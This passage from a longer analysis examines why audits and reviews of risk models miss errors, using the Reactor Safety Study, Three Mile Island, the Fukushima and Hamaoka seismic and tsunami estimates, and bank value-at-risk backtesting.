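The earlier peer review, of the 1974 draft, had worked badly. Reviewers had little time, and many of the people competent to review it worked for the reactor industry. Nearly everyone had trouble following a calculation from the main report through its eleven appendices. Some good comments got no reply or an evasive one. One reviewer told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his company had found in the draft were still in the final version. An audit can therefore detect errors that remain uncorrected, and its detection rate doesn't measure how many do.

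The group was much less sure about omitted scenarios. It counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Since 1975 nobody had shown any new accident sequence to be that important. Several hundred reactor-years of experience had also produced no recognised warning of a major accident that the study had missed, except possibly Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, but others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system and be confident that the total risk was well below the limit set by experience.

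The optimists were arguing from a short record. The group had not built its own model or independently verified the claim that the many sequences Rasmussen's team discarded added up to a negligible risk. It did better with hazards that the team had considered and dismissed. After reading the critics, it did not accept that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed negligibly to the risk.

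### Three Mile Island

Rasmussen's team had concluded that disturbances to normal running, small leaks of reactor coolant, and human error contributed importantly to the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulatory staff had not adjusted their priorities to match.

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable, but supported wider use of the method. It also agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. In its policy statement, the NRC quoted several of the group's findings, but not the one about small leaks. In the accompanying instructions, it asked staff for better data on human behaviour, again without mentioning small leaks.

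Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures had started the accident, and that deficient training had left the operators unprepared for what should have been a minor incident. One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, stressed in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that people had known this type of accident was possible, and had analysed and predicted it.

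The study included the right type of accident, and a reviewer had pointed to that type six months before the accident, so an auditor would have found no omission at that level. The forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who credit Rasmussen with correctly predicting several details that previous experts had not. They may be right, but his predictions did not help the operators.

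The treatment of the operators themselves was weaker. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had quite likely underrated people's ability to control an accident, because improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. They added that operators might also make matters much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, and that the event trees might have missed some important human errors. None of the seven had professional expertise in human factors, and they were surprised at how few outside critics had commented on the subject. Neither the study nor the review stressed that trained operators might misunderstand a small leak and turn down equipment that was working properly.

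Rasmussen's central estimate was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years by 1979, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of at least one melt by then. At the top of the study's uncertainty range, five times higher, the chance was about 10%. A single accident cannot settle the true rate, but this one fits the group's view that the range was too narrow. It fits less well with the conclusions of a review by Science Applications, Inc. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. If that applied to core melts, the chance of one by 1979 was well below 1%.

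### Later reviews of American plants

The NRC did improve its reviews. For the successor to Rasmussen's study, it commissioned outside committees and published their criticisms with its replies. According to the NRC, one committee, led by a former member of the Lewis group, called the study "a good report". That is praise for the quality of the work, and we can't tell from it how many scenarios were still missing.

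There is better evidence that fresh assessments find weaknesses. From 1988 the NRC asked every operator to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic risk assessment. In its summary of the programme, the agency counted more than 500 improvements that operators had made or proposed. Every plant took part, so none was selected because of an accident. However, the count includes small changes as well as large ones, and the operators were mostly examining themselves.

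The programme didn't find everything. In 2005, about three decades after the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin opened, reviewers realised that a burst pipe in the turbine building could flood rooms containing emergency pumps and electrical equipment. The science of 1975 was sufficient to identify this hazard, which depended on the layout of doors, drains and floors in one building.

External floods were an even more familiar danger. Lewis and colleagues had included floods and tsunamis in a list of eight events that could disable several safety systems at once, and described such events as mostly known and countable. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC required American plants to recalculate their flood hazards with current methods and data. Bloomberg reviewed the resulting correspondence in 2019 and found that 54 plants, the great majority of those operating, faced at least one flood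 hazard greater than they were designed to handle. Of these, 53 faced such a hazard from intense rain, 25 from rivers or streams, and 19 from storm surge.

The design basis is the most severe event that a plant is built to withstand, but spare margin or temporary barriers may let it survive something worse. Some of the new calculations were also deliberately pessimistic. The results therefore don't show that 54 plants were close to disaster, nor do they show that 54 risk models had omitted floods. But the old flood levels had stood through decades of inspections and licence renewals before an accident in Japan led everyone to recalculate them. A reviewer who checked only that a plant met its design basis would have passed nearly all of these plants.

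During an ordinary inspection of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, NRC inspectors found that the plan for protecting it from the Missouri River relied partly on stacking sandbags on top of floodgates too narrow to hold them. The operator disputed the finding, but the NRC upheld it in October 2010, and the operator strengthened the defences. The following June, the river surrounded the plant. The water stayed well below the level that the plan had to cover, so nobody can show that the inspection prevented an accident. But because the inspectors considered whether the sandbags would stay in place, they found a fault that a check for the existence of a flood plan would have missed.

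### What accident investigators say about audits

Most writing about failed audits starts from the other end, with an accident. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected 44 reports on major accidents and looked for counterfactual statements, meaning passages where investigators describe what could have happened but did not. An example would be a remark that a better audit could have revealed a corroded pipe. From these statements the researchers derived nine kinds of audit failure and sorted them into four groups:

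- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- They did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse, so nobody acted in time.
- People were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- The audit paid too little attention to critical hazards, either because it concentrated on paperwork or because it "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

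Only part of this evidence concerns omitted scenarios. Much of it concerns threats that auditors saw but underrated, or that people knew about but did not address. Most of these audits probably examined how a site managed safety rather than how anyone had calculated a risk, so the study is indirect evidence about risk models. Silent failure is the most relevant kind, and probably the most harmful, because it leaves managers more confident than before.

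In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. A gauge had stuck, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. British investigators found that audits had checked whether a system was in place but not whether it worked. For a risk model, this would be called a compliance review. Overfilling a tank was a familiar scenario with a safeguard against it, and the audits gave people no reason to doubt the safeguard.

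The safety analysis for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, was itself faulty. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, which another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to check independently. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. He thought everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

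He may well be right, since engineers look for things like fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct. But his conclusion is a judgement about something that did not happen, made by someone who knew where the fire had started. The same is true of every statement Hutchinson and colleagues coded. Before an accident, the fatal hazard is one entry among hundreds, and an auditor with limited time has to choose among them. According to an article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, investigators also often work under time limits and political pressure, and they look for people to blame and then accept these as causes.

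The selection of cases is a bigger problem than hindsight. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 plants have audits that concentrate on paperwork, and that this makes no difference to safety. If 44 plants had accidents, about 40 of them would still have such audits, and investigators would criticise those audits in their reports. To learn whether the paperwork mattered, we would need to know how the other 956 plants were audited. Hutchinson and colleagues wanted to learn what investigators mean by a bad audit, and these reports can show that. They were not trying to measure how often audits fail.

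Accident reports also leave out audits that succeed. When an auditor notices a missing flood scenario and the operator builds a wall, there may be no accident to investigate, and even a flood that the wall holds back may get only a brief entry in the plant's log. The 500 improvements at American plants are on record only because the NRC asked every operator what it had found.

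## Tsunami and earthquake estimates at Fukushima and Hamaoka

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan sent a tsunami into four nuclear plants along about 230 kilometres of coast. Unusually for accident reports, the records cover the plants that survived as well as the one that failed. At Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the water disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators, and fuel melted in three reactors. Onagawa, owned by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about the same height, yet its reactors shut down safely. Both companies had used the same method to estimate the highest tsunami their plants might face.

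### One method, two answers

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a method for estimating the tsunami a plant must withstand in February 2002. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) describe it in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*. Analysts first chose a source earthquake, the one that would cause the tsunami. The JSCE had divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and given each a maximum earthquake size based on a past earthquake. Analysts then varied details such as the position of the source and the angle of slip, simulated the wave for each variation, and used the highest water level as their estimate.

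The first step largely determines the answer, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. A difference of ΔM in magnitude changes the energy released by a factor of about 10^(1.5 × ΔM). Compared with a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, one of magnitude 8.6 releases about 45 times as much energy, and the 2011 earthquake released nearly 180 times as much. Varying the angles of a magnitude 7.5 source would not produce a comparable increase.

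TEPCO used earthquake sources of about magnitude 7.5, while Tohoku used sources of about 8.3 and 8.6. The table also includes a third plant, Tokai Dai-ni, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi.

| Plant | Source earthquakes | Estimated tsunami | Ground level of main buildings | Tsunami in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | Magnitude 7.5 | 5.7 m | 10 m (units 1 to 4) | About 13 m |
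| Onagawa | Magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 | 13.6 m | 14.8 m | About 13 m |
| Tokai Dai-ni | Similar to an earthquake of 1677 | 5.7 m | About 8 m | 5.4 m |

A compliance review would have checked whether each company chose a tsunami source that the method allowed, varied the source's details and reported the highest result. TEPCO and Tohoku would both have passed on the choice of source, although one estimate was more than twice the other. The fault was in the standard, which tied the size of future earthquakes to those already on record. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also found that it gave no guidance for a site with no known source nearby.

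A strict reviewer could still have failed TEPCO on a different point. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, argue that the company did not apply the method in full. The method required detailed site data to calculate run-up, the height water reaches as it moves up a slope. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) experts who visited after the accident thought TEPCO had left the plant's layout out of this calculation. Acton and Hibbs think a better run-up figure might have led to stronger defences, even if the estimated wave was still too small. But correcting the run-up figure would have left the assumed source earthquake at magnitude 7.5.

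The verdict also depended on which part of the method the reviewer applied. A 2007 paper summarising the method, whose lead author worked for TEPCO, stated that the design tsunami should be the highest "among all historical and possible future tsunamis" that analysts could estimate for the site. A reviewer who applied that principle instead of the list of segments would have asked TEPCO to assume a larger earthquake.

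Comparing the reports from Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi would have been more useful than checking either against the standard. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find it inconceivable that plants so close together had such different design earthquakes. The IAEA had recommended since 2002 that analysts consider hazards within 150 kilometres of a plant, and it raised the distance to 300 kilometres in 2010. The comparison required only existing science and a reviewer responsible for both plants.

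Onagawa is only partly a success for the method, because its owners had chosen the height of the site decades earlier. In 1968, a committee of the company's civil engineers interviewed local people and concluded that the highest likely tsunami was about 3 metres. They also knew about great tsunamis in 869 and 1611, but not how high the water had reached at the site. They still chose a ground level of 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, leaving it less than a metre above the wave. The 2002 estimate of 13.6 metres was close to the actual height partly by luck, since the real earthquake was larger than either of those assumed in the estimate.

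Tokai Dai-ni is better evidence that reassessment can work. Its owner raised its tsunami estimate from 4.9 to 5.7 metres using a source model from the local prefecture. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that it finished a 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps two days before the tsunami. Workers had not yet sealed the pipe openings in one pump pit, so water got in and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. According to Acton and Hibbs, it would almost certainly have lost all three without the improvements.

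### The 15.7-metre calculation

Three years before the accident, TEPCO's engineers had calculated a much higher tsunami. The details became public only in trials between 2017 and 2019, and Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* reconstructs them from court records.

In July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term evaluation of the same coast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and cause a large tsunami. TEPCO's estimate assumed that no such earthquake would happen there.

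The conflict became pressing in 2006, when the regulator asked operators to check their plants against a new seismic guide. The guide required them to consider tsunamis that were very unlikely but reasonable to postulate. Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineering group decided to adopt the government's evaluation. In spring 2008, a company working for TEPCO calculated that the water could reach 15.7 metres, while the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

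Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that the 2008 calculation based on the government's evaluation gave tsunami heights of 8.4 to 10.2 metres. These are probably heights at the shore, before the water climbed the slope. According to Acton and Hibbs, TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a 9-metre wave could run up to more than 15 metres.

The engineers had changed a structural assumption, and the estimate had nearly tripled. They began studying a breakwater and a seawall, but their superiors were unconvinced. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the department, later told prosecutors that he felt strong discomfort with the figure and thought it unrealistic to build defences for that height. He admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

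On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the JSCE to study the government's evaluation. The plant would keep its existing tsunami estimate until the JSCE reported. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart". His superior saw the decision as a way to gain time. Another engineer expected the JSCE to confirm that a sizeable tsunami could occur, because he knew of no technical material that contradicted the government's scientists.

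Consulting the JSCE was reasonable because it had the relevant specialists. But TEPCO was asking the society whose method had left out the scenario whether to include it, and TEPCO treated the omission as correct while it waited for an answer. The delay also held up work that didn't need an exact figure. In 2009 the tsunami group proposed that a team from several departments plan countermeasures, but the company turned this down too. One manager asked how TEPCO could expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with an undetermined water level, but the level was undetermined because TEPCO had referred the question to the JSCE.

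The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew little of this. In 2002 TEPCO voluntarily raised its tsunami estimate from 3.1 to 5.7 metres, which put the expected water level above the plant's seawater pumps. NISA did not review that analysis or update the licensing documents. A senior official confirmed to Acton and Hibbs that the agency had not commissioned or reviewed any numerical study of tsunami run-up at the plant.

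In February 2011, NISA allowed reactor 1 to run for another ten years after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment and whose scope did not include tsunami safety. Later that month, a NISA examiner warned Takao that the agency might issue instructions if a forthcoming edition of the government's evaluation suggested that plants couldn't withstand a tsunami. On 3 March, TEPCO staff asked the officials drafting that edition to change wording that could suggest great tsunamis had struck the area repeatedly. TEPCO gave NISA the results of its 2008 simulations on 7 March, four days before the disaster.

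In 2012, TEPCO stated that its employees had "never imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami. That may be true of a magnitude 9.0 earthquake along such a long stretch of the trench. In its post-accident report, the company pointed out that the actual event matched neither the earthquake in the government's evaluation nor a proposed repeat of the one in 869. But water above 10 metres would flood the generators whichever earthquake caused it, and TEPCO had a calculation in which the water rose that high. So analysts knew about the decisive scenario, but their company left it out while it waited for more research.

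TEPCO's engineers found the error in the tsunami estimate, but it was not corrected, as with the deficiencies in the Reactor Safety Study. The regulator did not examine the estimate, so Fukushima is not a case of a regulator's review missing an error. An outside auditor who asked for every tsunami calculation since 2002 could have found the 15.7-metre result without knowing any seismology, if TEPCO had answered fully.

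### Would a competent reviewer have objected?

Synolakis and Kânoğlu believe that specialists would have rejected the estimate. They support this with a close reading of TEPCO's last study before the accident, which the company presented at an international symposium on 26 November 2010. The study put the highest wave at 4.4 metres and added 1.3 metres for the tide, which gave 5.7 metres again. Their main criticisms are these:

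- TEPCO relied on nearby earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5. Good practice was to assume that the largest earthquake on record could happen anywhere along the coast, which would have meant at least 8.2.
- The study gave practically the same height for a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake just offshore, which should have puzzled an experienced modeller.
- The simulation divided the sea near the plant into squares 20 metres wide, too coarse to show the breakwater properly. In the same year, other modellers used 2-metre squares for a Greek harbour of about the same size.
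- The study appears to have treated the water level near the shore as the flood level on land, as if the sea rose like water in a bathtub.
- Nobody seems to have compared the result with recent tsunamis. Between 1992 and 2010, twenty tsunamis from earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 8.8 had reached maximum heights of 3 to 30 metres.

A reviewer could have made any of these points in 2010, so the case is stronger than most judgements made after an accident. It still doesn't prove that a review would have worked. A co-author of the 2007 paper on the JSCE method chaired the symposium session at which TEPCO presented the study. Synolakis and Kânoğlu wonder how disappointed the chair and the other co-authors must have been, but they don't report that anyone objected. In 2008, the American regulator had described Japanese methods for assessing tsunami hazards as among the most advanced in the world.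 People with relevant expertise knew about the estimate, but nobody had the job of looking for errors in it.

Acton and Hibbs also call the accident preventable, but because warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards, they write only that better practice "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster. In January 2011, the government's earthquake headquarters repeated its forecast of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, the region where the 2011 earthquake began two months later. The actual magnitude surprised seismologists.

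The two pairs of critics disagree about why the wave was so high at Fukushima Daiichi. Acton and Hibbs attribute its height to earlier waves that bounced off the land and reinforced the largest one. Synolakis and Kânoğlu call this analysis improper. Competent reviewers might have had the same disagreement in 2010, but they could still have agreed that a magnitude 7.5 source was too small.

TEPCO has defended its decisions by saying the science was unsettled. It said that the government's evaluation did not include a model of the wave source, and that more evidence from old sediments was needed to judge whether the 869 tsunami could recur. Japanese courts gave this view considerable support in 2025. In March, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, of professional negligence. In June, the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 judgment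 that had ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. In both cases, the judges held that the executives lacked sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami.

The courts were deciding whether individuals were liable for a disaster, which takes much stronger evidence than an auditor needs for adding a line to a risk model. Acton and Hibbs cite research on sediments suggesting that massive tsunamis had struck the region about once in a thousand years. Suppose an auditor in 2010 thought there was only a 10% chance that this research was right and that such a tsunami would flood the plant. Ignoring every other source of flooding, the yearly probability would be

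0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

According to Acton and Hibbs, international practice is to protect plants against natural events that occur as rarely as once in 10,000 years. By that standard, an auditor who was 90% sure the alarming research was wrong should still have kept the scenario in the model. As with rival models in a logic tree, unsettled science is a good reason to give a scenario a low weight, but giving it no weight requires evidence that it cannot happen.

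Whether the plant could have been ready in time is a separate question. Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that generators 6 metres above the plant's base would probably have survived, and estimate that putting them there would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A panel of the US National Research Council was less sure that raising the equipment would have been enough. A seawall would have taken longer to build, but TEPCO had almost three years between the 2008 calculation and the tsunami.

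### The international review of 2007

In June 2007, less than four years before the accident, ten specialists from nine countries and two IAEA staff spent six days in Japan comparing the rules and practices of the country's regulator, NISA, with international safety standards. Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), describes this kind of review as a way for regulators to learn from each other, "neither an inspection nor an audit". The reviewers did not assess any plant's tsunami estimate.

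The reviewers thought that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety and that NISA had investigated major events thoroughly. They considered NISA "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear power, although they suggested that the law could make this clearer. After the accident, Acton and Hibbs listed NISA's lack of independence from both government and industry among the likely underlying causes.

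The reviewers also noticed that Japan had no legal rules for events beyond the design basis. The explanation was that preventive measures already made the plants safe enough. Operators prepared for severe accidents and carried out probabilistic risk assessments voluntarily. The reviewers suggested (S8) that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to accidents beyond the design basis, but they did not include this among their five high-priority pieces of advice.

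Recommendation R5 was firmer, calling on NISA to use inspection and enforcement to ensure that operators learned from other plants, including foreign ones. The reviewers had found that events abroad usually didn't lead to countermeasures in Japan unless something similar happened in Japan too.

In December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant, near Bordeaux in France, and cut off part of its power. The regulator then ordered all 19 French nuclear stations to reassess their flood risks. All had to waterproof rooms containing emergency equipment, and some had to raise their dikes. The work took seven years and cost 110 million euros. Industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that Japanese experts knew about the flood but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants.

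A general review of the regulator identified two weaknesses that contributed to the accident, without considering tsunamis. Watertight generator rooms could have helped whether the source earthquake was magnitude 8 or 9. This counts in favour of reviews that don't depend on a list of scenarios. But the review's advice about events beyond the design basis was mild and accompanied by a lot of praise, and Japan still had no adequate protection in 2011.

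Such a review also can't certify a plant's earthquake estimate, because checking it was not part of the reviewers' task. During the mission, they visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. On 16 July 2007, sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook that plant harder than its design basis allowed for. The operating reactors shut down safely. A reader who knew only that international experts had just been there might have assumed that they had checked the earthquake estimate.

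### The representative wave at Hamaoka

After the accident, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and required operators to meet stricter standards before restarting their reactors. Chubu Electric Power applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on the Pacific coast. The plant is in the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough, so the estimate of how hard the ground might shake was central to the NRA's review.

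Engineers measure this shaking as acceleration, in gal. One gal is one centimetre per second squared, and gravity is about 980 gal. Xinhua's Chinese service reported in *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026) that the NRA accepted 1,200 gal as a reasonable maximum for Hamaoka in September 2023, after a nine-year review. The NRA had examined this hazard estimate at length, which NISA had not done for the tsunami estimate at Fukushima.

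There are two common ways to estimate how strongly an earthquake would shake a site. One adjusts records of past earthquakes for size and distance. The other simulates the fault breaking and calculates the resulting shaking. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, explains in *浜岡原発の基準地震動データ捏造のはじまりと動機* (2026) that the falsification at Hamaoka involved the second method. The simulations included random elements, so repeated runs produced different seismic waves, and Chubu needed a rule for choosing one.

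Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of waves under different conditions and picked the one closest to the average as the "representative" wave. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees actually picked the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look closest to the average.

A simplified example shows why this is hard to detect from the records. Suppose unselected simulations for a site give peak values that average 1,000 gal, with a standard deviation of 200, and the company wants 800. Its staff run the program 200 times, choose a wave that peaks at 800, and keep 19 others that average about 800. A reviewer who redid the sums would find no error, because the file contains 20 genuine simulations, a correctly calculated average and a representative wave close to that average.

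A reviewer who ran the program again would probably find this out at once. The average peak of 20 new waves has a standard error of 200/√20, or about 45 gal, so it would very probably fall between 900 and 1,100 gal. The comparison at Hamaoka was more complicated, because engineers compare more than the waves' peaks, but the same check applies. The reviewer would need either the simulation program or a record of every run, including those the company discarded.

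An outside committee investigating for Chubu reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect ground motion assessments involved misconduct, such as false explanations and concealment. It could not decide about the other 17 because too few records remained. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the committee concluded the falsification began no later than 2012, before Chubu applied to restart the reactors. Staff felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart.

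In 2019 and 2021, people raised concerns about falsified data, but senior managers dismissed them. Chubu was interviewing staff by December 2025 and disclosed the problem on 5 January 2026, more than two years after the NRA had accepted the estimate. In 2007, IAEA reviewers commended a Japanese system that let nuclear workers report problems directly to the regulator. Some of those reports had revealed falsified data at TEPCO. Insiders can tell auditors about problems that no document shows, but only if their warnings get past the managers responsible.

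The NRA might also have had reasons to trust Chubu. In July 2021, the company told the regulator that it had found mistakes in some of its ground-motion work while rechecking earlier results, and submitted corrections (Chubu Electric Power, *浜岡原子力発電所 敷地ごとに震源を特定して策定する地震動に係るコメント回答等について*, 2021). A reviewer could easily take this openness about small errors as a sign that the whole process was honest. Acton and Hibbs had also mentioned Chubu favourably in 2012 for strengthening Hamaoka against earthquakes beyond what the rules required.

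Nobody has established how far the manipulation changed the estimate. Chubu stated in *報告の概要* (2026), a summary of its report to the authorities, that it had been unable to confirm the effect on the choice of representative waves. The true maximum could be well above 1,200 gal or close to it.

### Falsification and structural error

Hamaoka should not count as a case in which technical reviewers missed a structural model error, because Chubu described a procedure that had not taken place. A reviewer could agree with every step of the description, and Chubu's model of the fault may even have been sound. At Fukushima, by contrast, TEPCO's choice of source earthquake was a structural error that anyone could see in the method and the magnitude. A reviewer who read that the nearby source was magnitude 7.5 could object that larger earthquakes were possible.

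Reviewers can find an omitted earthquake only if they know something from outside the file, such as the history of the coast or the assumptions at a neighbouring plant. Finding a falsified selection requires the original computer files, a fresh run of the model or a witness. More seismologists on the panel might have helped at Fukushima, but not necessarily at Hamaoka.

TEPCO's handling of the 15.7-metre result falls somewhere in between. Its engineers calculated it honestly, but the regulator did not receive it for almost three years. An audit that accepted the company's file as complete would have missed the result for much the same reason that the NRA missed the discarded waves.

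Estimates of what a passed audit is worth therefore need an allowance for dishonest records. In the earlier illustration, an analysis had a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and an audit that caught 80% of flaws reduced this to 2.2%. Now suppose that a fifth of those flaws are falsified records, which the audit never catches. After a pass, the chance of a flaw is

(0.08 × 0.2 + 0.02) / (0.08 × 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.90) = 3.8%

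More than half of the remaining doubt then comes from possible falsification. These proportions are hypothetical, but experiments with planted errors can't be used to estimate the real proportions, because the manuscripts and diagrams in those experiments accurately describe a flawed analysis.

The seriousness of the misconduct is disputed. J-CAST News reports in *中部電力の地震データ不正問題 「過剰な審査」「技術者の倫理喪失」と対立か、波紋広がる* (2026) that the committee rejected treating it as "fraud" or "tampering" and asked how far the pursuit of safety should go, which puzzled the regulator. If Chubu's staff thought the NRA was asking for too much, they could have openly argued for a lower figure. By hiding the choice, they prevented the NRA from judging whether they were right.

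In *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで*, Wakasugi (2026), a software engineer who read the committee's findings, notes that the causes the committee listed included features of the system that made misconduct unlikely to come to light. Chubu had an internal helpline and a scheme for experts from outside the responsible department to check the work, but neither stopped the practice. The committee also blamed the high degree of specialisation, which left others in the company unable to exercise control.

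The authorities required Chubu to report on what had happened, and it did so in March 2026. In September it announced that it would withdraw both restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned. It submitted an improvement plan in November, as Nippon.com reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

The NRA has so far declined to run an independent analysis, the check that would most directly expose this kind of falsification. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, asked it to do so on 24 November 2026 to prevent a recurrence. It refused, according to *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. Independent analysis has a precedent in Japan. The IAEA's reviewers recorded in 2007 that NISA had its technical support organisation cross-check operators' analyses when it licensed plants, although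 Acton and Hibbs found that this organisation did not use the JSCE method to review tsunami estimates.

There is less reason to recalculate Hamaoka's figures now that the plant's applications have been withdrawn, but its two reactors were among 17 at various stages of the restart review. The NRA could check the others without rebuilding every operator's model. It could pick a few simulations at random and rerun them, without telling the company in advance which ones.

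## Bank risk models before and after 2008

A bank learns every day how much it has made or lost, whereas an earthquake that would test the estimate for Hamaoka may not come for centuries. Auditors can therefore check a bank's risk model by outcome scoring as well as by examining its method. Many large banks passed both checks for years before 2007, then lost far more than their models had indicated.

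### How banks compute value at risk

The most common method is historical simulation. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that three of the five large American banks they studied used its standard form. The bank applies each day's price changes from some past period to its current holdings, which gives a hypothetical profit or loss for each day. The 99% value at risk is the loss that only 1% of those days exceeded.

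Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares and $200 million of top-rated mortgage securities. It has insured half of the mortgage securities and records that half as fully hedged, meaning that gains on the insurance should cancel any losses on those securities. To calculate its value at risk at the 99 percent level, the bank uses the last 500 trading days, about two years. One percent of 500 is five, so the value at risk is roughly the fifth-worst daily result.

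| Past day | Shares | Unhedged mortgage securities | Hedged mortgage securities | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −4.1 | 0.0 | 0 | −4.1 |
| Second | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Third | −2.9 | +0.1 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Fourth | −2.6 | 0.0 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Fifth | −2.4 | −0.1 | 0 | −2.5 |

The value at risk is $2.5 million. Mortgage securities make up two-thirds of the holdings but add only $0.1 million to it. The unhedged half of these securities barely changed in value while house prices were rising, and the hedged half adds nothing on any day because of how the bank booked it.

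Suppose that house prices crash, the mortgage securities lose 30% of their value, and the insurance turns out to cover only the first 4%. The bank loses $30 million on the unhedged half and $26 million on the hedged half. The total, $56 million, is 22 times its value at risk. Such a fall would take longer than a day, but the 500 days show no sign of it. An auditor who redid the calculation would still get a value at risk of $2.5 million.

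Real banks had the same problem. O'Brien and Szerszen report that banks used between one and five years of past prices, about three on average, so a typical calculation in early 2007 used prices from 2004 onward. Jorion (2009) points out in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that data from before 2007 reflected only a sustained rise in house prices.

### Counting exceptions

Backtesting compares each day's result with the value at risk estimated the evening before. A day with a loss larger than that estimate counts as an exception. In a year of 252 trading days, an accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5 exceptions and an accurate 95% model about 13.

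The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, turned this into a traffic-light rule for 99% models. A model with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. If it has five or more, the supervisor raises the multiplier that converts value at risk into required capital. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found in simulations that an accurate model stays in the green zone 89% of the time.

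We can calculate this audit's detection rate, which is rarely possible. If exceptions occur independently but twice as often as they should, the model has a 44% chance of staying green for the year, so the test catches 56% of such models. If they occur five times as often, it catches more than 99%. But these rates apply only to faults that affect that year's losses. A model that leaves out a housing crash can produce the right number of exceptions until house prices fall. Similarly, if a reactor's risk model leaves out floods, the plant's record won't reveal the omission in years without one.

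Many banks also tested value at risk against the wrong profit figure. Value at risk covers only changes in the value of positions held overnight, but banks' daily trading profits often include fees and gains from trades made during the day, and fees can hide a loss. In annual reports for 2005 to 2008, Frésard and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of the largest commercial banks left out both. Those banks averaged 6.1 exceptions a year, against 2.1 for banks that included both. The difference in what banks counted probably explains most of that gap, since banks that left out both still had significantly more exceptions after the researchers controlled for size, trading activity, country and year.

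The next table combines counts from Jorion and *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), a paper by a risk-software company. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed during 2008, and Jorion's count for UBS stops at 2007.

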